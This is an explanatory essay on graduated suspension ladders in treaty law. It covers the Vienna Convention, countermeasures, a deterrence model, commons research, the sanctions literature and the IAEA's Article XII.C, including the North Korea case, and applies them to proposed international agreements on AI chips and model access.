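# Graduated suspension of treaty benefits and its use in AI agreements

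## What a suspension ladder is and the law that permits partial withdrawal

Many treaties give members benefits in exchange for their promises, such as technical aid, nuclear fuel, lower tariffs or development money. Graduated suspension means withdrawing these benefits in steps when a member breaks its promises and restoring them when it complies again. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) contains such steps for nuclear assistance. Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement, a partnership that the European Union signed in 2000 with a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states, also contained them. More recently, researchers designing agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed similar benefits, mostly advanced chips and access to AI models.

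A suspension ladder addresses a problem with treaties whose only penalty is to end all benefits at once. If a member files a report late or keeps inspectors out of one building, the others must either let it pass or end the whole bargain. Ending it would hurt them too, because the offender would no longer have a reason to keep the promises it was still keeping. They will therefore usually let a small breach pass, and the offender can predict that they will.

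A suspension ladder is a set of agreed steps by which a treaty's benefits shrink and later return. Each step, or rung, has its own trigger, measure and condition for ending. The recipient is the state that receives the benefits and whose compliance is in question. The provider is the state, group of states, agency or company that supplies them.

### The parts of a ladder

A suspension ladder starts when a named body, or sometimes the provider itself, finds that the recipient has broken a particular commitment. The parties must then hold formal consultations, usually with a time limit, before anyone cuts a benefit. If the talks fail, the provider makes a first cut. Escalation rules set out what happens if the breach continues or grows, and the recipient gets the benefits back by meeting restoration criteria.

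In an invented example, a treaty on disease research commits a group of wealthy states to supply a poorer one with laboratory equipment, grants and training places. In return, the recipient declares all its high-security laboratories and admits inspectors. One year it declares a laboratory four months late and turns inspectors away from a storage wing. The treaty's council votes that the recipient has missed two duties, and sixty days of talks begin. The recipient blames a ministry reshuffle for the late paperwork, which everyone accepts, but it keeps the wing shut. The council then withholds new equipment but continues the grants and training. It still allows vaccine refrigerators under a carve-out, which exempts a use or group from a cut. If the wing stays shut for another six months, the grants will stop too. In the fourth month the recipient opens the wing, the inspectors find old furniture,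 and the equipment ships within thirty days.

The recipient in this story broke its duty to admit inspectors. But if the council had treated the locked door as proof of a hidden weapons programme, it would have raised a false alarm by finding a violation on a point where the state had complied. Thirty days of shipping can make up for a delayed delivery, but not for the loss of every grant and training place.

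### Suspension, termination, expulsion and outside sanctions

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that codifies how states make, interpret and end treaties, termination frees the parties from any further duty to perform, while suspension frees them only for as long as it lasts. Suspension does not otherwise change their legal relations under the treaty, and in the meantime they must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's return to operation. A partial suspension stops only some benefits, or part of one, for a time. The treaty stays in force, and the recipient must still do whatever it promised under the parts that continue, so in the invented case the duty to admit inspectors never lapsed.

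Some charters expressly provide for expelling a member state. The Vienna Convention offers a near equivalent, since the other parties to a treaty may unanimously agree to terminate it between themselves and a state in material breach. Expulsion may punish the state, but it also ends the other parties' treaty rights to inspect it and leaves no benefit to restore.

Sanctions can come from outside the treaty, as when the UN Security Council or a foreign government freezes assets or bans trade that the treaty never mentioned. The International Law Commission (2007), the UN's expert body for codifying international law, calls the word "sanction" imprecise in the commentaries to its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and the UN Charter uses only the term "measures". In practice, a provider needs less help from others to suspend a benefit than to impose sanctions, because it is withholding something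 it was itself supplying.

### The default rule: Article 60 of the Vienna Convention

A provider needs legal permission to cut a benefit only if it owes that benefit. A state may end a voluntary aid programme for any reason. Lawyers call this retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. But if a treaty in force obliges the provider to supply a benefit, the provider breaches the treaty if it stops supplying it without legal grounds. Benefits owed under a treaty are also the most likely to persuade a state to join, because the provider cannot withdraw them at will.

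Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a party may use a treaty's own right of suspension only against the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. Article 60 is the main exception for breach. It allows suspension "in whole or in part", but only after a material breach, which it defines as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or a violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment" of the treaty's purpose.

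That wording refers to the importance of the provision but not to the size of the violation. A trivial violation of a central provision might therefore count as material, while a flagrant violation of a minor one might not, though some lawyers read in a further requirement that the violation be significant. In 1967, before the Convention existed, Ceylon's delegation told the UN General Assembly's legal committee that it would often be hard to determine whether a breach was "material", as AALCO (the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization) recorded. Competent lawyers would disagree, for example, about whether declaring one laboratory late is a material breach.

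Who may act depends on the kind of treaty:

- In a treaty between two parties, the other party may suspend or terminate.
- In a treaty with more parties, all the others acting unanimously may suspend it or end it, either towards the defaulting state alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty, wholly or partly, between itself and the defaulting state.
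- Any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if the treaty is such that one party's material breach radically changes everyone's position. Arms control is the usual example, since one cheat can endanger all the rest.

The last option is a poor fit for a treaty that trades benefits for restraint. It releases a frightened party from its obligations, which may include its own restraint, when the parties probably want to reduce the offender's benefits and keep every limit in place. Requiring unanimity among the other parties lets any one friend of the offender veto collective action.

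A party that invokes Article 60 must notify the others of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months before acting, except in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, they must seek a settlement by peaceful means, and after twelve months without one, either side can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. A party that waits quietly also risks losing the right to invoke the breach, because Article 45 can bar a party that knows the facts and behaves as though it accepts the treaty's continued operation. Article 60 permits partial suspension but does not indicate which part of the treaty, or how much of it, may be suspended.

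### Countermeasures

A second body of law, on countermeasures, fills some of these gaps. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation but that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer stop and repair the harm. The treaty stays in force, and the injured state is excused for not performing under it. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which restate the law and are not a treaty, set the conditions. They require a prior wrongful act but not a material breach, so a small violation can justify a small response.

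Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the other state to meet its obligations, notify it of the decision and offer to negotiate. The call and the notification may go out close together or even at the same time, so this step involves much less consultation than most ladders do. The injured state may skip the notification and the offer to negotiate when it needs to take urgent measures to preserve its rights. The commentary gives the example of a wrongdoing state that could empty its foreign bank accounts before a warning period ran out.

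A countermeasure must be proportionate, meaning commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights at stake. The Air Service Agreement arbitration, which the International Law Commission discusses, shows how loose this test is. France had refused to let Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal held that the suspension was not clearly disproportionate, because it weighed the principle at stake for American air transport policy as well as the airlines' losses. It admitted that its appraisal was "very approximative". One arbitrator, Reuter, accepted the test but seriously doubted the result.

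In the other dispute, the International Court of Justice found the response disproportionate. Hungary had refused, without justification, to complete a joint system of dams on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river, which deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. A provider that sets the size of its own cut must guess which of these cases a later tribunal will find more similar. The provider takes less risk if it suspends the same obligation that was breached or a closely related one, as the United States did, although the articles do not require this.

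Under the articles, countermeasures may aim to induce compliance but not to punish. A state should therefore choose reversible measures as far as possible, so that it can later resume performing the obligations it suspended. Some measures cannot be reversed; if a state withholds advance notice of an activity, for example, giving the notice afterwards serves no purpose. The countermeasure must end once the wrongdoer has stopped and made reparation. It must be suspended earlier if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

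A state may not suspend certain obligations, including those that protect fundamental human rights, whatever the other side has done. The commentary cites a UN committee that distinguished putting pressure on a governing elite from causing suffering among a country's most vulnerable groups. Exempting medical supplies from suspension follows the same reasoning.

The scheme's main weakness for a provider is that the provider acts at its own risk. If it misjudges whether a breach occurred, its countermeasure is itself a wrongful act, even if the provider sincerely believed there was a breach. The articles also focus on injured states. They leave open how far other parties may go, describing practice as limited and embryonic. They do not cover action by international organisations, so they offer little guidance to an agency that distributes benefits on behalf of its members.

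### What a written ladder adds

The parties to a treaty can replace all of these rules with their own. The Vienna Convention allows suspension under a treaty's own terms, towards all parties or just one, and Article 60 does not override a treaty's own clauses on breach. The International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures likewise apply only where no special rule displaces them. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, for example, a member may not decide on its own that another member has committed a violation. Even if it wins a case and the other member does not comply, it needs authorisation from the Dispute Settlement Body before it suspends trade concessions.

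Drafters can therefore attach a modest consequence to a late report without anyone having to argue that the report was essential to the treaty's purpose. They can name the body that makes the finding and let it decide by majority, so that no single ally of the recipient can block it and no provider has to risk legal liability by acting on its own reading of the evidence. This second change seems to me the larger one, because otherwise the first state to act would fear being held liable for a false alarm. Drafters can also fix the size of the first cut in advance, so that the recipient accepts it when joining and the parties don't have to argue about proportionality afterward.

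The treaty also binds the provider, so a provider that skips an agreed consultation phase breaches it, however serious the recipient's own breach. Drafters also need to decide whether the ladder is the only permitted response. If they leave this open, a provider that finds the first steps too slow may claim that the law of countermeasures still lets it suspend more benefits sooner.

### Why the question arises for AI

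Several proposals for AI agreements offer states benefits in exchange for restraint. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering access to safe AI technology to countries that join a regime of stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that states may import the most advanced AI chips only if they comply with international safeguards. The penalty is again all-or-nothing, because a non-compliant state can buy none of these chips, although the members reassess if its conduct improves. The default law would also be slow for AI agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives a state five days to clarify a suspected violation, whereas suspension under Article 60 normally requires three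 months' notice.

Four terms recur in these proposals. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. Capability is hard to measure before training ends, so proposals often limit compute instead; *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for example, uses a ceiling on the compute that goes into training one AI. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model without its developer. With remote access, a user sends requests to a model on the provider's machines and receives only the answers. A provider can switch off remote access within hours, but it cannot recall weights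 that a recipient has already copied.

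## When partial cuts deter better than total withdrawal, and when they do not

Drafters who write their own ladder must decide how much each rung takes away. If the recipient is certain that the provider will act, a threat to withdraw everything always deters more than a threat to withdraw a fifth. Partial cuts can still work better, mainly because providers are more willing to make them and because they leave the recipient something to lose. They also fail in predictable ways, and drafters can use a simple model to help identify when.

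### How large a cut must be

Suppose a recipient gets benefits worth B in each period, say a year. It can break a rule once and immediately gain g. If the treaty's council finds a violation, the provider withholds a share s of the benefits for the next T periods. The council detects a real violation with probability p and wrongly finds that a complying state has committed one with probability q.

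Later losses count for less. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much less: with d = 0.9, a loss of 100 next year weighs as much as a loss of 90 today. The first year of a cut therefore costs the recipient d·s·B in today's terms, the second year costs d²·s·B, and so on up to year T. The whole suspension costs s·B·D, where

D = d + d² + … + d^T = d(1 − d^T)/(1 − d).

A recipient that violates gains g and expects to lose p·s·B·D. One that complies gains nothing and still expects to lose q·s·B·D to false alarms. Compliance pays when

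g ≤ (p − q)·s·B·D.

If B = 100, d = 0.9, T = 4, p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, then D is about 3.10, and cuts of different sizes compare as follows.

| Share cut | Cost of one suspension to the recipient | Largest gain the cut deters | Honest state's expected loss from false alarms, per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62 | 34 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 155 | 85 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 310 | 170 | 15.5 |

Drafters can also use the formula to work out how large a cut they need to deter a given gain. To deter a gain of 60, they need a cut of about 35 percent. To deter a gain of 200, even a total cut for four years is too small, so they would need a longer suspension or better inspections. A longer suspension can make up for a smaller cut only up to a point, because distant years count for little. A 20 percent cut that lasts forever deters gains up to 99, far less than a total cut deters in four years.

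The formula bases the size of the cut on the violator's gain, whereas the World Trade Organization's equivalence rule bases it on the injured member's loss. These can differ widely, since a state that hides a laboratory may gain a great deal without yet causing anyone a measurable loss.

False alarms hurt honest states and weaken deterrence, because a state that may suffer the cut anyway has less reason to comply. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974), an economic theory of law enforcement, argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime for the same reason. If a compliant state were as likely to suffer the cut as a violator (p = q), no cut of any size would deter violations.

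In the table, deterrence and the expected loss to an honest state both grow in proportion to the cut. The ratio of deterrence to expected loss is 11 whether the cut is 20 percent or total, so a smaller cut does not by itself improve the trade-off. Better inspections do improve it. If the council halves its false alarm rate to 0.025, the ratio rises to 23.

The model rests on several assumptions:

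- The recipient knows p, q and the size of the cut, and it weighs risks by their average cost.
- It gains g once and keeps it, even if the council finds the violation.
- The cut always follows a finding, starts in the next period and ends after T periods, whatever the recipient does meanwhile.
- A 20 percent cut hurts exactly a fifth as much as a total one.
- The recipient cannot replace what it loses, and it faces no other penalty, such as a damaged reputation.

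Most of the arguments for and against graduation come from relaxing one of these.

### Threats that providers will carry out

The least realistic assumption is probably that the provider always makes the cut after a finding, because ending all benefits hurts the provider too. Suppose the provider would carry out a 20 percent cut 90 percent of the time but a total cut only 15 percent of the time. The 20 percent cut then deters gains up to about 31, and the total cut deters gains up to about 26. With these numbers, the 20 percent cut deters better whenever the provider's chance of carrying out the total cut is below 18 percent.

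The cost of suspending a benefit depends partly on the kind of benefit. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) studied 174 episodes of economic sanctions between 1914 and 2000. It notes that financial sanctions, mostly cuts in aid, were the least costly at first to the state imposing them and may be easier to maintain than trade controls. A provider whose own companies profit from supplying a benefit will find it harder to carry out a threat to suspend it.

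A partial cut also leaves something to withdraw later. In the example, a state that has lost 20 percent of its benefits still receives 80 a year, and the threat of losing that too deters further violations that would gain it up to about 136. After a total cut, the provider has nothing left to withhold unless it can extend the suspension.

### Marginal deterrence

When a state chooses between violations, the difference between their penalties matters as much as the size of either. Stigler calls this marginal deterrence. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Under Stigler's rule, expected penalties should rise at least as fast as expected gains, so that an offender never profits by moving to a larger offence.

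A government might gain 200 from barring inspectors, and 250 from both barring them and building a forbidden stockpile. If either course brings a total cut in treaty benefits, the government expects to lose 186 either way, so it also builds the stockpile. If barring inspectors alone brings only a 50 percent cut, and adding the stockpile still brings a total cut, the government nets 107 from the first course and 64 from the second, so it doesn't build the stockpile.

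Under the lighter penalty, governments that stand to gain between 85 and 170 from barring inspectors will bar them, though they would have complied under the threat of a total cut. Graduation on these grounds makes sense only if some states will commit the smaller violation anyway, or if the larger violation is so much worse that preventing it justifies several more of the smaller ones.

### Room for error

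Small cuts let a council act on weaker evidence. Suppose it cuts 20 percent of benefits on ordinary evidence, with p and q as before, and withdraws the remaining 80 percent only on near-conclusive evidence. It obtains such evidence against one violator in ten and, mistakenly, against one honest state in two hundred. Together, the two steps deter violations that would gain a state up to about 58, while an honest state loses about 4.3 per period. For each unit an honest state loses, the council now deters about 13 units of gain instead of 11.

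Partial cuts can deter better than total withdrawal when the size of the cut matches the strength of the evidence. The same reasoning supports partial penalties for ambiguous findings under an AI agreement. The advantage would disappear if stronger evidence were no better than weaker evidence at telling violators from honest states.

Errors also matter when states decide whether to join. With an annual false-alarm rate of 5 percent, an honest state would wait 20 years on average for a wrongful four-year suspension, so it would spend about a sixth of its time suspended. It would lose about a sixth of the treaty's benefits if suspensions were total, but only about a thirtieth if they withdrew 20 percent of benefits. A state that finds the treaty's restrictions burdensome might join only if suspensions are partial.

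Some violations are real but almost accidental, like the late laboratory declaration in the invented treaty on disease research. Stigler argues that such a first offender is very unlikely to offend again after even a light punishment, so a heavy penalty adds to the burden without preventing many more violations.

### Evidence from shared resources

The best-known evidence for graduated sanctions comes from political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water without a central authority. *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight features of the arrangements that lasted. The fifth is graduated sanctions, under which users who broke a rule were likely to face a penalty that depended on the seriousness and context of the offence.

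Ostrom thought the important feature of graduated sanctions was that they are forgiving at first. Game theorists had assumed that communities sharing a resource could hold together only through a "grim trigger", in which everyone responds to one user's overuse by overusing the resource too. A treaty whose only penalty is to end the bargain is similar.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked Elinor Ostrom's list of design principles against 91 later studies. Thirty-six cases reported both whether the community had graduated sanctions and whether it had managed its resource successfully. Thirteen of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions had succeeded, compared with 4 of the 16 without them. Cox and colleagues call the principle "moderately well supported".

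The comparison does not show that harsh penalties cause failure, because a community without graduated sanctions might have had severe ones, weak ones or none at all. Enforcement mattered too. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, three forest communities all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. The association was also stronger for another of Ostrom's principles, that those who monitor the resource should be its users or answer to them, which 35 of 38 cases fitted. In the model's terms, raising p and lowering q may do more than adjusting s.

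A longer historical record is less favourable to graduated penalties. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) coded the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some with records spanning more than six hundred years. Fewer than half the rules in Spain and the Netherlands carried any penalty. Graduated penalties were rare in the Netherlands and almost or entirely absent in Spain and England.

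Where graduated penalties did occur, they could rise steeply. In 1621 the Dutch common of Exel fined users six stuivers for each sheep above their allowance, doubled the fine for a second offence and left the penalty for a third to be set later. In Coevorden, a farmer who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder, paid another if he had not branded them within eight days, and then lost the animals. De Moor and colleagues conclude that commoners reserved graduated penalties mainly for immediate threats to their resources, such as unburied carcasses and broken fences. This is nearly the opposite of the usual argument that graduation allows leniency in small matters.

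The sample consists of commons that survived for generations, so it shows that a community can last without graduated penalties, but not that such penalties are useless. Informal penalties, such as a neighbour's warning, were not recorded in the archives and may have served as the first step that the recorded penalties lack.

Experiments can compare mild and severe penalties directly. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024), laboratory participants shared a resource and penalised one another. Some groups used strict sanctions, while others based sanctions on a person's history of breaking the rules. Graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term. This is better evidence than the village studies, though the participants were not governments and had no rival supplier to turn to.

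Who profits from the penalty may also matter. In a simulation by Zosh and co-authors, a planner who could not return the fines to the population arrived at graduated sanctions, at least when the simulated users decided by comparing similar situations. A planner who could return them arrived at draconian sanctions. By analogy, providers that may keep or reassign withheld benefits could have a reason to prefer large cuts. This is one argument for holding those benefits in reserve until the recipient complies.

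The closest theoretical result for cooperation between states comes from Jobst Heitzig, Kai Lessmann and Yong Zou, who in 2011 analysed repeated games in which countries contribute to a public good such as lower emissions. Under their strategy, a country that contributes too little in one period owes more in the next, in proportion to its shortfall, and the others owe correspondingly less. They proved that under fairly general conditions no country gains by deviating from it, and the group has no incentive to renegotiate after a violation. A grim trigger does create an incentive to renegotiate, because once a country has cheated, everyone would be better off forgiving it than carrying out the threat.

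The result supports proportional penalties when the other parties gain from imposing them. It applies less well to treaties in which one party provides benefits in return for another's restraint, because the provider may itself lose by cutting the benefits and the violation may be hidden.

### How small cuts fail

A recipient can accept a small cut in exchange for the gains from a violation. In the example, a state that gains 50 from a violation expects to lose 37 to a 20 percent cut, for a net gain of 13. If it complied, it would expect to lose 3 to false alarms. It therefore violates, and may do so again whenever the chance returns. A partial cut to real benefits deters even less if the recipient can reallocate what is left, because it will give up its least valuable uses first. A 20 percent cut then hurts less than a fifth as much as a total one.

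A recipient can also divide a large violation into small ones. Suppose a forbidden project would yield 60 in a single step and bring a 50 percent cut in benefits, which is enough to deter it. The recipient instead takes six yearly steps worth 10 each. Inspectors detect each step only one time in ten, and the council treats each as minor and cuts benefits by 20 percent. That penalty deters only steps worth up to about 3, so the recipient still gains by taking each one.

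Repeated violations raise the risk of discovery. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. This comes to 47 percent for the six steps, and he adds that the authorities learn an offender's habits after each arrest. But a single finding late in the series does little good if the council still treats it as a first minor offence. The steps may also be worth more to the violator together than separately, for example when the last one completes a weapon.

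Finally, slow pressure gives the recipient time to adapt. Suppose that once a dispute begins, the recipient finds substitutes each year for 30 percent of the benefits' remaining value to it. Over four years, it then loses 205 instead of 310 under an immediate total cut, and 100 instead of 183 under a ladder that withdraws 25, 50, 75 and then 100 percent. Adaptation weakens the ladder more because the largest cuts come when the recipient needs the benefits least.

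Iacoviello (2025) argues in *International Economic Sanctions* that gradual escalation gives a target time to find substitutes and signals that the other side lacks commitment. The example is the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members restricted its credit and banned sales of military parts, but they exempted oil for fear of hurting their own economies and widening the war. Italy stockpiled goods, diverted its exports and asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings to the state. The members later gave up enforcement. This case doesn't show that the slow pace caused the failure, though, because faster sanctions that still exempted oil might also have failed.

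### The dispute over gradual and sudden sanctions

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw". They argue that imposing sanctions slowly lets the target find other suppliers, build alliances and rally its population. As their main statistical evidence, they report that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national product, against 1.6 percent for failures, excluding the extreme case of Iraq. Successful sanctions also lasted an average of 4.4 years, against 8.4 for failures.

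Neither figure measures how quickly the sanctions were imposed. The first concerns the size of the cost, and a government can impose a large cost in stages. The second concerns duration, which is partly a result of success or failure, because sanctions usually end once they work and often drag on when they don't. Hufbauer and colleagues recognise that causation runs both ways, since long episodes attract other powers that help the target, and that help prolongs the episode. Their regressions include the cost to the target, which is associated with success, but not how gradually the sanctions were imposed. The data therefore give some support to the view that small cuts fail, but the case against gradual cuts rests mostly on reasoning and examples.

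The statistical findings are also disputed. *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (Drury 1998) reanalysed the data from an earlier edition of that book with a different statistical method and found that most of the relationships supporting its recommendations were statistically insignificant. Researchers also disagree about how to count success. *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (National Academies 2000) describes how both sides of the debate cite the same 34 percent success rate. One side says it is higher than sceptics had claimed, and the other says it comes from doubtful methods. Later tests, using a newer dataset that covers threats as well as imposed sanctions, still link success to severe costs for the target and to the involvement of international institutions.

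Some comparisons seem to favour broad sanctions over narrow ones. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that conventional trade and financial sanctions change the target's behaviour about 40 percent of the time, and most narrowly targeted ones about 20 percent. McMaster, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Sanctions as a Tool of Economic Statecraft*, recommend comprehensive multilateral sanctions with humanitarian exemptions and clear objectives. But governments may choose narrow sanctions when they care less about the outcome, which would lower the success rate of those sanctions regardless of their design.

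Severe sanctions can also fail to win concessions. *How not to sanction* (2022) examines the UN sanctions on Iraq between the two Gulf wars and the sanctions the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018. Both imposed crippling costs and produced no observable concessions. A target has little reason to give way if it doubts that doing so will bring relief, and a larger cut does not remove that doubt.

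All of these success rates are skewed because records of imposed sanctions leave out the best results, the threats that worked and so never had to be carried out. Iacoviello notes that large countries once often got their way by threat alone, so mainly the hardest cases reached actual sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues had to drop eleven threat cases from their regressions because a sanction that nobody imposed has no measurable cost.

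The model shows that the violations a threat fails to deter can be a misleading guide to how well it works. If a hundred states have possible gains from a violation spread evenly between 0 and 200, the threat of a total cut deters 85 of them. The council finds about nine of the 15 that violate, all with so much to gain that they are likely to hold out under pressure. The threat of a 20 percent cut deters only 17 states, and the council finds about 50 violators, many with moderate gains that they might give up after a warning. Someone who looked only at the cuts actually made could easily conclude that small cuts work better, although the threat of a total cut prevented five times as many violations.

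For a treaty ladder, the most useful part of the sanctions record may be how success varied with the aim and the relationship between the two sides. Sanctions with modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for all others. Sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases when the two sides had been on cordial terms and in 19 percent when they had been hostile. A treaty member that has locked one storage wing looks more like the modest and cordial cases. Hufbauer and colleagues make their argument about speed specifically for ambitious goals, so it counts against answering a secret weapons programme with a small first cut and then waiting, but not against using that cut for a late report.

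They also acknowledge that speed is hard to achieve when it matters most. Decisive sanctions over a target's national security usually need many countries, and bringing those countries together takes time. The UN embargoed Iraq quickly in 1990, but the slow, indecisive response to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 was more typical. Parties to a treaty can do some of the bargaining before they know which state will face a penalty, by agreeing on a large cut for grave violations.

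## The IAEA Statute's steps from non-compliance to loss of assistance

The states that founded the IAEA in 1956 decided in advance who would find a violation and what kinds of penalty could follow, but not how large a penalty should be or how long it should last.

Under the IAEA Statute, a member planning a peaceful nuclear project can ask the Agency to help it obtain fuel, equipment and expertise. In return, the member promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts safeguards, which are the inspections and records that let the Agency check where nuclear material goes. A Board of Governors, which now has 35 members, approves projects and judges compliance. All member states meet once a year in the General Conference, and a Director General heads the staff.

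### The steps in Article XII.C

Article XII.C sets out what happens when a recipient breaks these conditions:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.
2. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the recipient to remedy it "forthwith".
3. The Board must report the non-compliance to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.
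4. If the recipient does not take full corrective action "within a reasonable time", the Board may direct the curtailment or suspension of assistance, call for the return of materials and equipment, or do both. It may direct cuts in help from other members as well as from the Agency.
5. The Agency may also suspend the state's membership rights under Article XIX.

The first three steps are compulsory and the last two are optional. The Board takes these decisions by a simple majority of members present and voting, and two-thirds of its members make a quorum. If only a quorum of 24 members voted, 13 votes could therefore suspend a state's assistance, and the state's allies could not veto the decision.

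The steps are in an odd order for a ladder, because the Board must report a state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions on its whole economy, before it may withhold even a training place. This gives the Board a reason to avoid formal findings. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, notes that "non-compliance" has no agreed definition and argues that it means a material breach, serious enough for the Council's attention. The Board made no finding of non-compliance in the cases of South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–08, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities and the Board considered the breaches very serious. Carlson attributes such failures to declare to problems such as poor training and weak national regulators.

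Article XII.A.7 gives the Agency a similar power over individual projects. If the recipient does not take the requested corrective steps within a reasonable time, the Agency may "suspend or terminate assistance" and withdraw what it or a member supplied for the project. Only this paragraph provides for termination, and only Article XII.C provides for curtailment, the clearest basis for a partial cut.

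Suspending a state's membership rights is harder than withdrawing its assistance. Under Article XIX.B, the state must have "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it. The Board must recommend the suspension, and two-thirds of the members present and voting in the General Conference must approve it. A state could therefore lose its assistance after one uncorrected violation while keeping its vote.

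In 1981, after Israel bombed a safeguarded Iraqi research reactor, the IAEA Board recommended that the General Conference suspend Israel's technical assistance and consider suspending its membership rights. The Conference cut the assistance. Weeks of lobbying by the United States and other Western countries delayed the suspension of membership, according to *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), by the US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. This was not an ordinary use of Article XII.C, because the Conference was punishing an attack on another member's reactor.

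### What the drafters left open

Article XII.C does not specify the length of the deadline or the size of the cut. A "reasonable time" could be a week or several years, and a curtailment could cancel one course or nearly the whole programme. The Board does not have to make the cut proportionate to the breach, and the article exempts no uses, including medical ones.

The Statute has no criteria for restoring benefits. A state that takes full corrective action has presumably earned its benefits back, but the Board has no duty to restore them and no deadline for deciding. Israel lost its assistance in 1981, and in 1994 it asked the IAEA General Conference to put restoration on the agenda.

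The Statute is much more exact about unpaid dues. Under Article XIX.A, a member loses its vote if it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two years. The General Conference may still let it vote if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. Both the trigger and the penalty are fixed, and the member knows how much it must pay to regain its vote.

Vagueness lets the Board adapt to complicated cases. Carlson accepts that this may look like an advantage but warns that inconsistent decisions could damage the credibility of safeguards.

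### From single projects to whole countries

Article XII was written for a state that asks for help with a project and then misuses that help. The state breaches the same agreement that provides the help, so if it diverts one shipment of fuel, the Agency can stop the next.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 widened the Agency's task by obliging members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, whoever supplied it. The Agency bases the resulting agreements on INFCIRC/153, which never uses the term "non-compliance". According to Carlson's account of the negotiations, the negotiators thought that each agreement had to spell out the inspection rights in Article XII.A, but that the Board's powers under Article XII.C applied regardless.

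Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 lets the Board make the reports in Article XII.C of the Statute if the Agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, which is the closest these rules come to a consultation phase.

The Board can therefore act without proving that a weapons programme exists. This limits one kind of false alarm, because barring inspectors is itself a breach. But the benefit a state loses may be unrelated to its breach. A government that hides a plant it built with its own money can lose the Agency's help with something like cable manufacturing.

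### North Korea, 1993–94

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and by July inspectors had found inconsistencies in its declarations. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. The samples of plutonium and waste matched neither that history nor each other, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Inspectors could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium, whether grams or kilograms. They asked to see two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste, but North Korea refused because it said the sites were military.

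The Board passed six resolutions on the dispute in under 16 months. In the first, on 25 February 1993, it called access to the sites essential and urgent. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT, and the Board repeated its demand six days later. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, but did not cut any assistance.

In June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT, then claimed a unique status under which it would accept only limited inspections. The Board passed another resolution in September and a fifth in March 1994, after North Korea blocked inspectors at its reprocessing plant, where it separated plutonium.

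The crisis peaked after North Korea began unloading fuel from a small reactor in May 1994 without letting inspectors set aside selected rods. Later measurements of those rods could have shown whether it had secretly removed fuel in earlier years. By early June it was too late to set the rods aside, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes the situation as irreversible. On 10 June the Board suspended all non-medical assistance under Article XII.C.

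In this case, the "reasonable time" between the finding of non-compliance and the cut in assistance lasted more than 14 months. The response window for the fuel rods, the period when other states could still act usefully, closed days before the Board used the one penalty it controlled. Cutting assistance at that point could not save the evidence, though an earlier cut might not have saved it either.

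A draft of the resolution had 18 sponsors, a majority of the Board. It exempted medical aid, including scanning equipment, according to *IAEA Set to Penalize North Korea*, a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. The Board chose to include this exemption, as Article XII did not require one.

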